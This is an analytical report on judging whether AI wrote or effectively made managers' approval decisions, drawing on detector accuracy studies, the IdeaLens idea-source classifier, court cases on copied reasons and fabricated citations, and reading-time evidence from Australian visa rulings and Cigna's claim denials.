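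A detector score of 0.6 does not mean that an AI wrote 60% of the text. Visokay and colleagues examined essays and scientific texts for which the AI's share of the words was recorded. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which an AI had written less than a quarter of the words, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those in which an AI had written more than three-quarters. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes how detectors also struggle with human-written Arabic that an AI has lightly edited.

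The last row of the table is ambiguous in another way. Some scientists surely used AI in 2023–25, so many of the flags may be right. But the flag rate varied widely by subject, and Pangram's ranged from 2% of chemistry abstracts to 27% of theology abstracts. Across the recent abstracts and their AI rewrites, scores were higher for text with more long words and academic vocabulary, and lower for text with more numbers. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or their prose may look more like an AI's. If the second explanation is even partly right, a policy memo is more likely to be falsely flagged than an engineering report full of measurements.

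If a good detector flags a text of reasonable length, an AI probably contributed substantially to the wording. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence, because people who try to disguise AI text can often evade detectors altogether.

### Short texts, other languages and unusual writers

A detector adds up many small hints, and a short text contains few of them. Makers therefore set minimum lengths. Chambers and Kelley mention 300 words for Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, and 1,000 characters (roughly 200 words) for an early OpenAI tool. Visokay and colleagues left out web pages with less than 500 characters of text, around 80 words, because they did not think the distinction meaningful below that length. Above it, their two detectors went wrong in different places:

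| English pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram model: false flags | Binoculars: false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Government (.gov) sites, any length | 3.4% | 4.7% |

Binoculars does better on longer texts, as expected, but the open Pangram model does worst on the longest pages. Its mistakes also clustered on particular websites, and the researchers suspect that it was reacting to the sites' templates rather than the writing.

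*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free, widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh. Fakespot's detector, whose makers probably did not have Kazakh in mind, wrongly flagged 25.5% of human passages, but 87.6% of 50-word human excerpts. Another detector flagged 81.4% of human passages and on the whole gave human texts higher AI scores than machine texts, so an inspector would have been right more often by reversing its verdicts.

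Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. On a collection in eight other languages, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model caught 36% of the AI texts and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71%. Among older pages that mix English with another language, the open model wrongly flagged 28.5%, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%. Test results from English essays may therefore not apply to a multinational company whose managers write partly in English and partly in Polish.

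Some of the evidence on how detectors treat unusual writers comes from detectors that are too outdated to use now. In 2023 Liang and colleagues showed that several popular detectors flagged non-native writers of English more often than native ones. Turnitin replied that its own tool had this bias only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar bias against autistic writers in about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. With all posts cut to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small but statistically significant. However, OpenAI released that detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to current tools.

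In a newer, more reassuring test, Isley and colleagues used GPTZero and found no sign that international applicants, or those who had to take an English test, were falsely flagged more often than others. Most of these applicants had finished a degree, and they were writing 250 to 500 words with care, so the result is weaker evidence about hurried notes by people with weak English.

### Approval notes and other internal records

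A project file at the company contains texts of very different lengths. The AI's assessment runs to several pages, but the company discloses that an AI wrote it, so an inspector doesn't need to detect that. The manager's rationale may be a paragraph to a page long. The approval note may read, in full: "Approved. Within budget, engineering study satisfactory, risks acceptable. Proceed subject to standard conditions and quarterly reporting to the finance committee."

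That note has 20 words, while the average document in the November test had 751. A manager and a chatbot could write the same sentences, and no detector, however good, could then tell them apart. The inspector should not run a detector on notes like this.

For longer rationales, there seems to be no published test of AI detection on internal business or official records in which the researchers knew who wrote each text. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024 and found AI text in 105 of them, about 0.3%. Nobody knows how many of the reports really contained AI text, so this result doesn't show how accurate Pangram is. The paper based its choice of Pangram on an earlier evaluation by Jabarian and Imas, whose texts included news, fiction, blogs and résumés. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) also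 used Pangram to measure how much AI government authors used in their documents. The .gov pages in the table above give false positive rates for official writing, but they cover only two free detectors and public web pages, and there is no matching figure for how many AI texts those detectors would catch.

Templates can also distort a detector's results. If the legal department wrote the standard paragraphs years ago, the detector may measure the department's style instead of the manager's. If someone used a chatbot to draft the template, the detector may flag every rationale built on it, including those with a few original sentences that a manager wrote with care. In either case the error repeats, so 200 flagged rationales on one template could reflect a single mistake. The inspector should therefore delete the standard wording before testing what remains.

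The remaining text may be too short to test. An inspector could then combine one manager's notes for the whole year, which might total 4,000 words at 20 words each. This is statistically sound for detecting a watermark, as long as repeated phrases count only once. It is untested with ordinary detectors, and it would mix notes the manager wrote with notes she didn't.

The inspector can, however, measure a detector's false positive rate on the company's own records. Hardly anyone had a capable chatbot before late 2022, so practically every flag on a rationale from 2021 is a mistake. The studies of web pages, abstracts and admissions essays all used older texts in this way. If a detector flags none of 300 old rationales, its false positive rate on such texts is probably below 1%. That rate applies to newer rationales only if the templates and the kind of people writing have stayed roughly the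 same.

To estimate the detection rate, the inspector would need the company's AI to write some rationales in the usual format, and would then count how many the detector caught. Both trials together take perhaps a day, and they tell the inspector more about these files than any published benchmark. (How much a flag then proves also depends on how common AI-written rationales are in the company.)

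### Traces that need no detector

Sometimes the file contains plainer evidence. A rationale may open with "Certainly, here is a revised version" or end with an offer to make it shorter. It may contain an unfilled blank, such as "[insert project name]", or the asterisks that chatbots use to mark bold type. The "This description" in the NEH spreadsheet was a fainter trace of this kind, since an official explaining a decision would be unlikely to begin that way.

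Web addresses often end in a tag that records where a visitor came from, and links copied from ChatGPT may have a tag that names it. Word-processor files can record who created the document, when, with which program, and how many minutes it was open for editing. If a 900-word rationale has three minutes of editing time, it was not typed in that file.

Each of these clues proves only a narrow fact. A tagged link shows that somebody found the source through ChatGPT, perhaps while researching a text she wrote herself. An editing time of three minutes shows that somebody pasted the text in, possibly from her own email. The "author" on record may be whoever made the template years earlier. A leftover chatbot phrase is stronger evidence, because people do not write such phrases by accident, but it may relate to only one paragraph.

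The absence of traces is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. One read-through is enough to catch and delete a chatbot's greeting, and pasting the text into a web form does not carry over the original file's metadata. There seem to be no published counts of how often such traces survive in business records, so an inspector cannot assume that an AI-written rationale would have contained one.

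Style can also point to a particular AI. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Three of the models were right about 98% of the time or more when the text came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Punctuation was part of the evidence. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. For eight other developers, the best model was right only 35% of the time, and it almost never identified the exact version of a recent system. An inspector might use style to check whether a flagged rationale came from the company's own AI or from a chatbot that the manager used privately. The result would be a hint at most, since some AI systems write very much like Claude or GPT, and word processors change quotation marks automatically.

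In the company's case, the inspector has a simpler check because the AI's assessment is in the file. She can compare it with the manager's rationale, as one could compare the two NEH spreadsheets. If they share a long run of identical words, somebody almost certainly copied one from the other, and the times on the two documents will usually show which came first. The inspector should ignore template wording and anything that also appears in the proposal, because the manager and the AI could both have taken it from there. This test detects only copying from the AI's saved output, so a manager who had the AI rephrase its assessment would pass. But it works on a single sentence, in any language, and the manager can see the evidence for the accusation herself.

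## Does AI-written text show that the AI made the decision?

Even if the comparison proves that the company's AI wrote the rationale above the manager's name, the manager may have made up her mind before she asked the AI to write anything. The company may say so, and it could well be right. Executives have long had assistants write their letters, and people don't take this as evidence that the assistants made the decisions in them.

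AI-written text alone is weak evidence that a manager delegated the decision to the AI. The evidence is stronger if the AI also supplied the reasons, and stronger still if the text contains something that the manager could not have signed in good faith after checking it.

### Words and ideas can come from different places

*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, such as its claims and their order, as opposed to the words that express them. Either a person or an AI may be the *source of ideas*, and either may be the source of the words. All four combinations could easily occur in an office.

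| Words | Ideas | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | A manager doubts the demand forecast for a new warehouse and types two paragraphs on why she is rejecting it |
| AI | Human | She puts the same doubts in rough notes and has a chatbot turn them into two paragraphs |
| Human | AI | She reads the AI's assessment, closes it, and retypes its reasons in her own words |
| AI | AI | She asks the AI for reasons to go with its recommendation and pastes in the result |

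A detector of AI text would probably flag an explanation in which a manager had a chatbot write up her own doubts, but not one in which a manager reworded the AI's reasons. Both results would mislead an inspector who wants to know who did the thinking. A company that knows its inspectors use detectors also has a reason to encourage managers to reword what the AI wrote.

Even the source of the ideas does not settle who decided. A manager who pasted in the AI's reasons may have spent a morning on the file, agreed with them, and seen no need to rewrite them. Another manager may have approved a project in March without reading the file, then written her own reasons in December when she heard that an inspector was coming. The AI would still have made that decision, even though the words and ideas in the record were hers.

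### How IdeaLens looks for AI ideas

IdeaLens, which Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026, is a detector for the source of ideas. Its makers faced an awkward problem, because nobody has a large collection of documents labelled by who thought of their contents. They used labels for the words instead and then removed the words:

1. They took about a million web pages of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that on such pages the words and the ideas usually came from the same source.
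2. A general AI model reduced each page to an outline, typically of 12 to 16 items. Each item has a role, such as "Evidence" or "Rebuttal", and a short description of its content.
3. An AI model then paraphrased the outline, so that leftover phrases could not give away who wrote the page.
4. The researchers trained a classifier to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline alone.

To judge a new document, IdeaLens has an AI model outline it, then classifies the outline without the paraphrasing. The researchers set the threshold so that IdeaLens flagged 1% of a large set of human-written pages.

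The paraphrasing seems to have worked. Pangram 4 rated nearly all the paraphrased outlines as AI text, including those of human pages, while IdeaLens could still tell the outlines of human pages from those of AI pages. The researchers also trained a second classifier on the full text of the same pages, with the same labels. It behaved like an ordinary detector, so IdeaLens's different behaviour must come from the outlines.

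In the main experiment, an AI wrote new documents from prompts that included progressively more of the plan of an existing human-written document. The AI chose all the words every time, and only the amount of human planning changed.

| What the prompt took from the human document | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document and topic | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
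| Also the central theme | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of the parts | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Theme and the content of every part | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

When the plans came from AI-written documents instead, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% at every level, so it was not just responding to longer prompts.

The flag rate drops sharply only once the person supplies the content of each part, so a document can be flagged even when a person made the decision. Suppose a manager decides to reject a port expansion because she distrusts the contractor, and she tells the AI to write a page rejecting the project mainly on that ground. Her input is roughly at the "central theme" level, where IdeaLens flagged 86% of documents. A flag would correctly indicate that the AI thought of most of the page's content, but it could mislead an inspector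 about who made the decision.

IdeaLens is more useful for clearing people whose drafts an AI has reworded. Across 12 collections of documents in which an AI had polished, rewritten or written up a person's ideas, it flagged about 5% of documents on average, while Pangram 4 flagged 56%.

Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which people write up an AI's ideas. Seventeen computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the stories themselves. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these new stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. With so few stories, IdeaLens's true rate could be from about 54% to 79%. The stories it missed mostly followed their outlines but added new events or details of an imagined world. A manager who retypes the AI's reasons and adds two facts about the site might avoid detection in the same way, although the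 additions would be some evidence that she had thought about the project.

### General models, and the 50 stories behind their scores

In the November 2026 test of general AI models, Desai and colleagues asked each model to judge the ideas separately from the prose. On the full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the ideas 89–90% of the time, and IdeaLens was right 87% of the time. Because of Claude Fable 5.2's cost, the researchers ran it only on a sample of 860 documents, where it was right 97% of the time and IdeaLens 86%.

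These figures give equal weight to each of the four combinations of words and ideas. The only documents available with AI ideas in human words were the same 50 stories, so they make up a quarter of each model's score. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 49 of them, Opus 5.5 in 32, and Gemini 4 Argon in 15. On the other three combinations, the leading models were within about five points of each other. The 50 stories therefore account for almost all of the 17-point gap in overall accuracy between Fable 5.2 and Argon.

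Fable 5.2's result is impressive, and it means that retyping AI-written text hides its origin less reliably than it did a year ago. But a short story is very different from a funding rationale. Nobody has yet tested whether any model can recognise an AI's reasons for approving a warehouse once a manager has put them in her own words.

Peer reviews, in which experts assess scientific papers, are the closest material in these studies to an approval file. On one collection, IdeaLens gave an average score of 77 out of 100 to reviews that an AI wrote from the paper alone, 68.5 to reviews that an AI wrote from a reviewer's notes, and 4 to human reviews that an AI only polished. So a reviewer who studied the paper, took notes and had an AI write them up scored much closer to one who did nothing than to one who wrote the review and had an AI polish it. Rajendhran and colleagues treat the ideas in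 reviews written from notes as shared between the reviewer and the AI, and give them no correct label.

IdeaLens also caught a smaller share of reviews that an AI had written without human help (65% to 92%, depending on the collection) than of AI-written stories (97%). It caught only 51% to 79% of stories from four newer AI models. The outline can also vary, because an AI model writes a new one each time. For documents near the threshold, five outlines of the same text all led to the same verdict only about half the time.

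IdeaLens needs enough text to outline, and its training pages all had at least 500 words. A short rationale such as "Approved, within budget, risks acceptable" contains no argument to trace to a person or an AI. In longer rationales, IdeaLens tends to score an idea as AI if its details could apply to any similar subject or if it leaves out costs and drawbacks, and as human if it cites a source the reader could look up or mentions an unsolved problem. Many managers wrote vague, upbeat rationales before chatbots existed, and IdeaLens may score those as AI too, so it needs the same trial on old files as any other detector.

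### The dispute over an AI-written op-ed

On 24 August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published a column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury secretary's purchases of government bonds. The AI detector Pangram labelled the text 100% AI. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI, as he does for everything he writes. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

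Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended him. Gigot said the test was whether a column reflects "an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt that this one was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. In a follow-up that Roush (2026), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, quotes at length, Gigot compared AI to the speechwriters whom politicians and chief executives employ. He added that decades of experience had formed Druckenmiller's views on markets. (Gigot does not let his own staff have AI draft their columns.)

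Spiers, an opinion columnist, argues in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that people think through language, so a writer who hands the wording to an AI also hands over the structure of the argument and the thinking behind it. She therefore rejects the comparison between AI and a human editor, who in her view sharpens an argument the writer has already made.

Spiers's point holds for some managers. Someone who has to write down why a project deserves $14 million may discover that she doesn't know, and an AI that writes the page for her removes that check. But people also think by reading, doing calculations and arguing in meetings, so a manager who wrote nothing may still have considered the project. An op-ed consists of its argument, so if the AI supplied Druckenmiller's argument, little of the column was his. A funding decision is different because a manager can make it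 for one reason and sign a page that gives four others.

Gigot's defence rests on what he knew about the author, and an inspector can look for the same kind of evidence about a manager. If the minutes of a May meeting show her calling the contractor unreliable, and the AI produced its assessment in June, she held that view first. Gigot offered nothing so specific, and Rajendhran and colleagues point out that he cited no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. IdeaLens put the probability that the op-ed's ideas came from an AI at 98.3%, above its threshold of 86.3%, but the researchers caution that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it.

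Spiers also calls Druckenmiller's argument the long-held consensus of Wall Street. If she is right, an AI asked to criticise the bond purchases would probably have produced much the same argument as he would have written alone. A tool given only the argument would then have little chance of telling whether he had believed it for years or first read it that morning in the AI's output. The same is true of many business decisions, because any competent person or AI would give the same reasons for them.

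Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* added a note to another column that month, by Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, saying that AI had condensed a longer draft. This broke the newspaper's rules, which forbid using AI in the writing process. But if Hausmann wrote and kept the longer draft, it would be much better evidence of whose ideas the article contained than any detector's score. A manager who has an AI edit her written reasons for a decision can protect herself by saving her original draft.

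### Judges who copied their reasons

Courts had to decide what copied reasons prove long before anyone could copy them from an AI. A leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. After a 30-day trial, the judge found all of them liable and awarded $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written submissions, without saying so. He wrote 40 in his own words, and the other seven were a mixture.

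The province's appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that the judge had reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court disagreed. Canadian law presumes that a judge has acted with integrity and impartiality, and *Judicial Plagiarism or Simply Lack of Originality?* (2013), a legal commentary, explains that anyone challenging the judgment must rebut that presumption with cogent evidence. Copying rebuts it only if it would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge had not "put her mind to the evidence and the issues" and decided independently. The Supreme Court discouraged extensive unattributed copying, but held that it was not enough by itself to overturn a decision.

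The judges looked for signs of independent thought and found them in the part the trial judge had not copied. He had stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages the plaintiffs asked for. He had also rejected some of their key arguments, which the Global Health Rights summary cites as evidence that he had considered the issues himself. A program comparing the two texts would have flagged about 87% of his paragraphs as copies, and an inspector who relied on that figure alone would have wrongly concluded that he had not made the decision himself.

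The Supreme Court found that the judge had made the decision but had got much of it wrong, and it dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. An inspector likewise should not treat a bad decision as proof that nobody made it.

Appeal courts sometimes reject copied judgments. In *University of Alberta v Chang* (2012), discussed in ABlawg (2012), the judgments consisted of passages pasted from both sides' written arguments. Alberta's appeal court sent the disputes back for a new hearing so that they would receive "a proper adjudication".

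An inspector has less reason to presume that the manager made the decision than a Canadian appeal court has to presume that a judge did, unless the company's agreement requires that presumption. A judge takes an oath and hears both sides in open court, and in *Cojocaru* anyone could have confirmed that the judge sat through 30 days of evidence. The manager may have received only the AI's submission, and the file may contain no sign that she spent even an hour on it.

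The Supreme Court's way of reading the judgment transfers better. The inspector can set aside whatever the manager copied and study what remains. For example, the AI might have recommended $14 million, and the manager might have approved $12 million because a neighbouring site already had a rail link, which the assessment never mentioned. In that case she probably thought about the project herself, even if she copied the other nine-tenths of her rationale from the AI. If nothing remains, the inspector learns less, because a manager who thought about the project and agreed with every word would also have left the text unchanged.

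### What an invented citation proves

AI systems sometimes cite documents that do not exist or misquote real ones. An inspector can at best tell from style who chose the words, but an invented citation also shows that the signer either did not check that item or checked it and signed anyway. Anyone who had looked for the source would have found that it did not exist.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in the Court of Appeals of Georgia, involved both copied reasons and invented sources. The trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer. In *Cojocaru*, the copying gave readers reason to suspect that the judge had not examined the arguments, but other passages suggested he had. The Georgia order leaves much less doubt that the judge had not tried to read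 the two cases, because anyone who tried would have found that they did not exist.

However, a fabricated citation says little about who made the decisions behind the rest of a document. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an appeal in which 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He explained that he had written the first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and not read the result before filing it. If that is true, the arguments began as his, and ChatGPT added the false quotations while editing. The quotations prove that he did not check the finished brief, but they don't show that ChatGPT decided to appeal or chose the grounds.

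In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained false quotations. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research and that his office had released a draft by mistake. The errors showed that nobody had checked the quotations before the ruling went out under his name, but not whether he had already decided that the lawsuit should go ahead.

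Courts mostly focus on who is responsible for such errors, and they hold the signer responsible regardless of what software produced them. As in the NEH case, that doesn't establish how much thought anyone gave to the decision.

In a company's files, an invented reference is more likely to involve a page number or a figure than a court case. Suppose a manager's rationale relies on "the load tests in section 7.3 of the engineering study", but the study ends at section 6. The inspector can verify this in a minute, but she should first rule out other explanations. The manager may have read an earlier version of the study, mistyped the number, or copied the reference from an engineer's email. A false reference does not prove that an AI wrote the passage, because people were citing sources they had not read long before AI existed.

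Both the number and the importance of false references matter. One wrong section number alongside 12 correct references shows a lapse. If eight of 12 references are false, the manager can hardly claim to have checked the document as a whole. If her only stated reason for approving a bridge was load tests that don't exist, the company would need evidence other than her written reasons to show that she reviewed the project. A rationale without false references proves very little, because an AI can cite a study correctly even if the manager never opens it.

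## What do very short approval times and unopened files prove?

A correct citation doesn't show whether the manager opened the engineering study, so the inspector has to check the approval log and the access log. These records can prove that she didn't read a file before approving it. They are much weaker evidence that she did read it, and a person can sometimes decide properly without reading the whole file.

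### How long a file takes to read

The basic calculation is

*minimum reading time = words in the file ÷ words read per minute*

Adults read ordinary English prose at about 240 words a minute. Suppose the AI's assessment of a warehouse project has 1,200 words, and the attachments come to 150 pages of about 300 words each. The assessment takes five minutes to read, and the whole file takes a little over three hours. If the file reached the manager at 10:00 and she approved the project at 10:03, she probably didn't finish the assessment. If she approved it at 10:30, she had time to read the assessment and about an eighth of the attachments.

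The result is rough because people skim and because drawings and contract terms take different amounts of time to read. An inspector can allow for this by repeating the calculation at three times the normal reading speed and relying on it only if the approval time is still too short. Timing a competent colleague reading the actual file is better still. Both methods estimate only reading time, and weighing a $14 million project takes longer than reading about it.

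### The minister who had 43 minutes

Australian judges have several times had to decide whether a minister had time to consider what he signed. The immigration minister can cancel a foreigner's visa on character grounds and must exercise some of these powers personally. In practice, officials summarise the case and draft the reasons, as the AI does at the company, and the minister signs.

The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). The minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Carrascalao and Taulahi, over their past links to motorcycle gangs and, in Carrascalao's case, his criminal record. On 14 December 2016 the court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The minister cancelled both visas again that evening, while the men were still in detention.

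| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | The court orders the men's release |
| 7:37 pm | Officials email the Carrascalao papers, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | They email the Taulahi papers, about 330 pages |
| 8:03 pm | The minister's aide phones to report typing errors in the Carrascalao papers |
| 8:08 pm | Officials send corrected papers |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Taulahi's visa |
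| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Carrascalao's visa |

The judges rebuilt this timeline from emails, a text exchange, officials' sworn statements and the times the minister wrote by hand when he signed. They assumed that someone needed at least five minutes to print and sort each set of papers, so the minister could not have seen any before about 7:42. That left at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he turned to Taulahi's papers as soon as they arrived and finished them before going back to Carrascalao's, he had 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao.

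He would have had to read 16 pages a minute to finish 700 pages in 43 minutes. The judgment gives the length in pages, but at an assumed 300 words a page, the two files contained about 210,000 words, which would take 14½ hours to read at normal speed and nearly five hours at three times that speed. The officials' summaries and draft reasons alone came to 41 pages, which would have taken about 51 minutes to read once, or 43 minutes if the pages averaged 250 words. He also had to circle options, sign, and fill in dates and places by hand.

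The law required an "active intellectual process", meaning the minister had to apply his own mind to the merits of each case. The judges did not calculate a reading speed or require him to read every page, and they accepted that officials could summarise material for him. But at a minimum he had to understand the summaries, check the draft reasons and work out whether he needed any of the attachments.

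The judges also considered whether he might have done this work earlier. They inferred that he had not seen drafts that afternoon, because an official had told colleagues to show him only the final versions. He knew something of both men from his first decisions, but he had made those seven or eight months before, partly on secret information that he did not use the second time.

Both sets of signed reasons stated that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but his belief did not settle the question because he had not had enough time. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under an Australian rule, if a party could explain what happened but stays silent, the court may more confidently draw an inference that the other evidence already supports. The court set aside both cancellations.

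The 8:03 phone call showed that somebody in the minister's office had read the Carrascalao papers closely enough to find typing errors, but the caller was the aide. Signs of careful reading in a file may come from someone other than the person who signed.

Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, agrees that the minister could not have considered over 700 pages in 43 minutes, but calls the rest of the judgment inconsistent. The judges found that the minister had not properly considered either case, yet they rejected other complaints partly because he had considered particular matters. For example, they did not accept that he had paid mere lip service to the letters from Carrascalao's lawyer. Donnelly replies that with so little time, nobody could know whether the minister had looked at the letters.

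The judges have a partial answer, because Carrascalao had to prove that the minister ignored the letters, and 43 minutes is plenty of time to read a few pages. Another of Donnelly's complaints is stronger. The judges relied on the minister's signed reasons to find that he had considered whether to act without giving the men notice, though they had just declined to accept what the same document said. An inspector can use a short approval time to show that nobody read the whole file, but not to show which pages the person skipped.

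### When did the reading start?

An approval log usually records when someone signed but not when they started reading. That missing start time was central to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019). Frederick Chetcuti had come to Australia from Malta at age two and served 24 years for murdering his wife. The minister had agreed that a court should quash his first decision to cancel Chetcuti's visa, and planned to make a new one immediately.

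Staff put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. At 10:14 an official emailed his office that the court had quashed the old decision and that he was "now able to consider the submission". He signed at 10:25. He had 11 minutes to read the pages if he started after the email came, or up to 69 if he started before it. His lawyers accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short.

The judge who first heard the case thought that the minister could have started at any time after 9:16, and dismissed the challenge. On appeal, two of the three judges found it more likely that he had started after 10:14. The officials' paper asked him to consider the case once the old decision was no longer in force, and recorded that his office had agreed. He had also signed a statement that he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf for this decision, although none had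 been provided. The majority thought that someone who had read the papers properly would have noticed and corrected this error. They also held it against the minister that he had not called his office's liaison officer as a witness, since the officer could probably have said when the minister started.

The evidence was more evenly balanced than in *Carrascalao*. An entry in the office's document system recorded that the papers were for the minister to consider early that Monday "while awaiting notification", which suggests that someone expected him to start before 10:14. The dissenting judge thought he probably had, and considered the uncorrected statement standard wording that did not show how long he had read. If the papers had been electronic, an access log showing when he opened them might have settled the argument.

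The first judge also recorded that one 46-page attachment had taken more than 20 minutes to read, or about 2.3 pages a minute. At that pace, the whole file would have taken nearly an hour, which fits within 69 minutes but not 11.

### Times that the courts accepted

On the day Chetcuti won that appeal, another minister spent one hour on the case and cancelled his visa again. The file had more than 160 pages, but the minister also had a detailed summary from officials. In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), a Federal Court of Australia judge dismissed the challenge to the new decision.

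The judge reasoned that someone who had too little time for even a cursory performance of the necessary tasks did not do them properly. But having enough time for a cursory performance does not prove that the person did more than that, so a court then has to look at the substance of what the person did. Chetcuti pointed to two errors that the minister had left in the draft reasons, one of them about who had issued a warning in 2012. The judge thought them too minor to show that the minister had not engaged with the case.

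In *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), the file was longer, but the Federal Court of Australia likewise dismissed the case. The minister had 414 pages and certified below his signature that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on them. Victoria Po'oi's lawyer argued that he could not have considered so much in that time, and that the anonymous official who drafted the reasons had really made the decision.

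| Case | Pages | Time the court found or accepted | Pages per minute needed | Full reading at normal speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao*, 2017 | about 700 | at most 43 minutes | 16 | 14½ hours | Decisions set aside |
| *Chetcuti*, 2019 | about 130 | at most 11 minutes | 12 | 2¾ hours | Decision set aside |
| *Chetcuti*, 2020 | over 160 | 1 hour | 3 | 3⅓ hours | Challenge dismissed |
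| *Po'oi*, 2025 | 414 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 | 8½ hours | Challenge dismissed |

(The reading times again assume 300 words a page.) None of these ministers had time to read everything at normal speed, so the courts do not demand it. Reading the whole file in the time available would have meant covering 12 or 16 pages a minute for the decisions the courts set aside, and three or four for the ones they upheld. Four cases with different facts do not establish a legal threshold. Still, a practised reader with a good summary can skim four pages a minute and stop at important passages, but at 12 pages a minute can do little more than turn the pages.

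The judge in *Po'oi* distrusted this kind of comparison because he thought it rests on assumptions about how well the minister reads and sifts documents, and about which documents matter. The last assumption is a serious problem for inspectors too, because 300 pages of bank statements may add nothing to a one-page total. Reading ability matters less when the gap is as wide as in *Carrascalao*. Part of the judge's concern applies only to courts, which must avoid remaking a political decision that the law gives to a minister.

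The judge also gave weight to the certified time. An inspector should be more careful with it, since anyone can write "1 hour 40 minutes" on a form. But the figure is easy to test when someone signs many decisions. The minister was working through several cases over a weekend, so an inspector could add up the certified times and compare the total with the hours he was in the office.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

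ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna that show extremely short approval times. The documents concern a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's program compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness, and flagged any that did not match. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches.

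Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims at a time.

An average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't rule out some careful reviews, but it limits how many there could have been. If doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the rest, the average would be exactly 1.2 seconds. So at most 1% of the claims, about 3,000 out of 300,000, could have been reviewed for two minutes or more.

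Cigna's monthly scorecards for its doctors support the same conclusion. They show that one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of about 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation requires only the number of rejections and a calendar, so an inspector can use it when no log records the time spent on each case.

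Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that patients had already received the care, so the decisions concerned only who would pay. It would not answer further questions. But Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, that the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an administrative hassle. In 2025 a US court let legal claims against Cigna over the system proceed, without deciding the facts.

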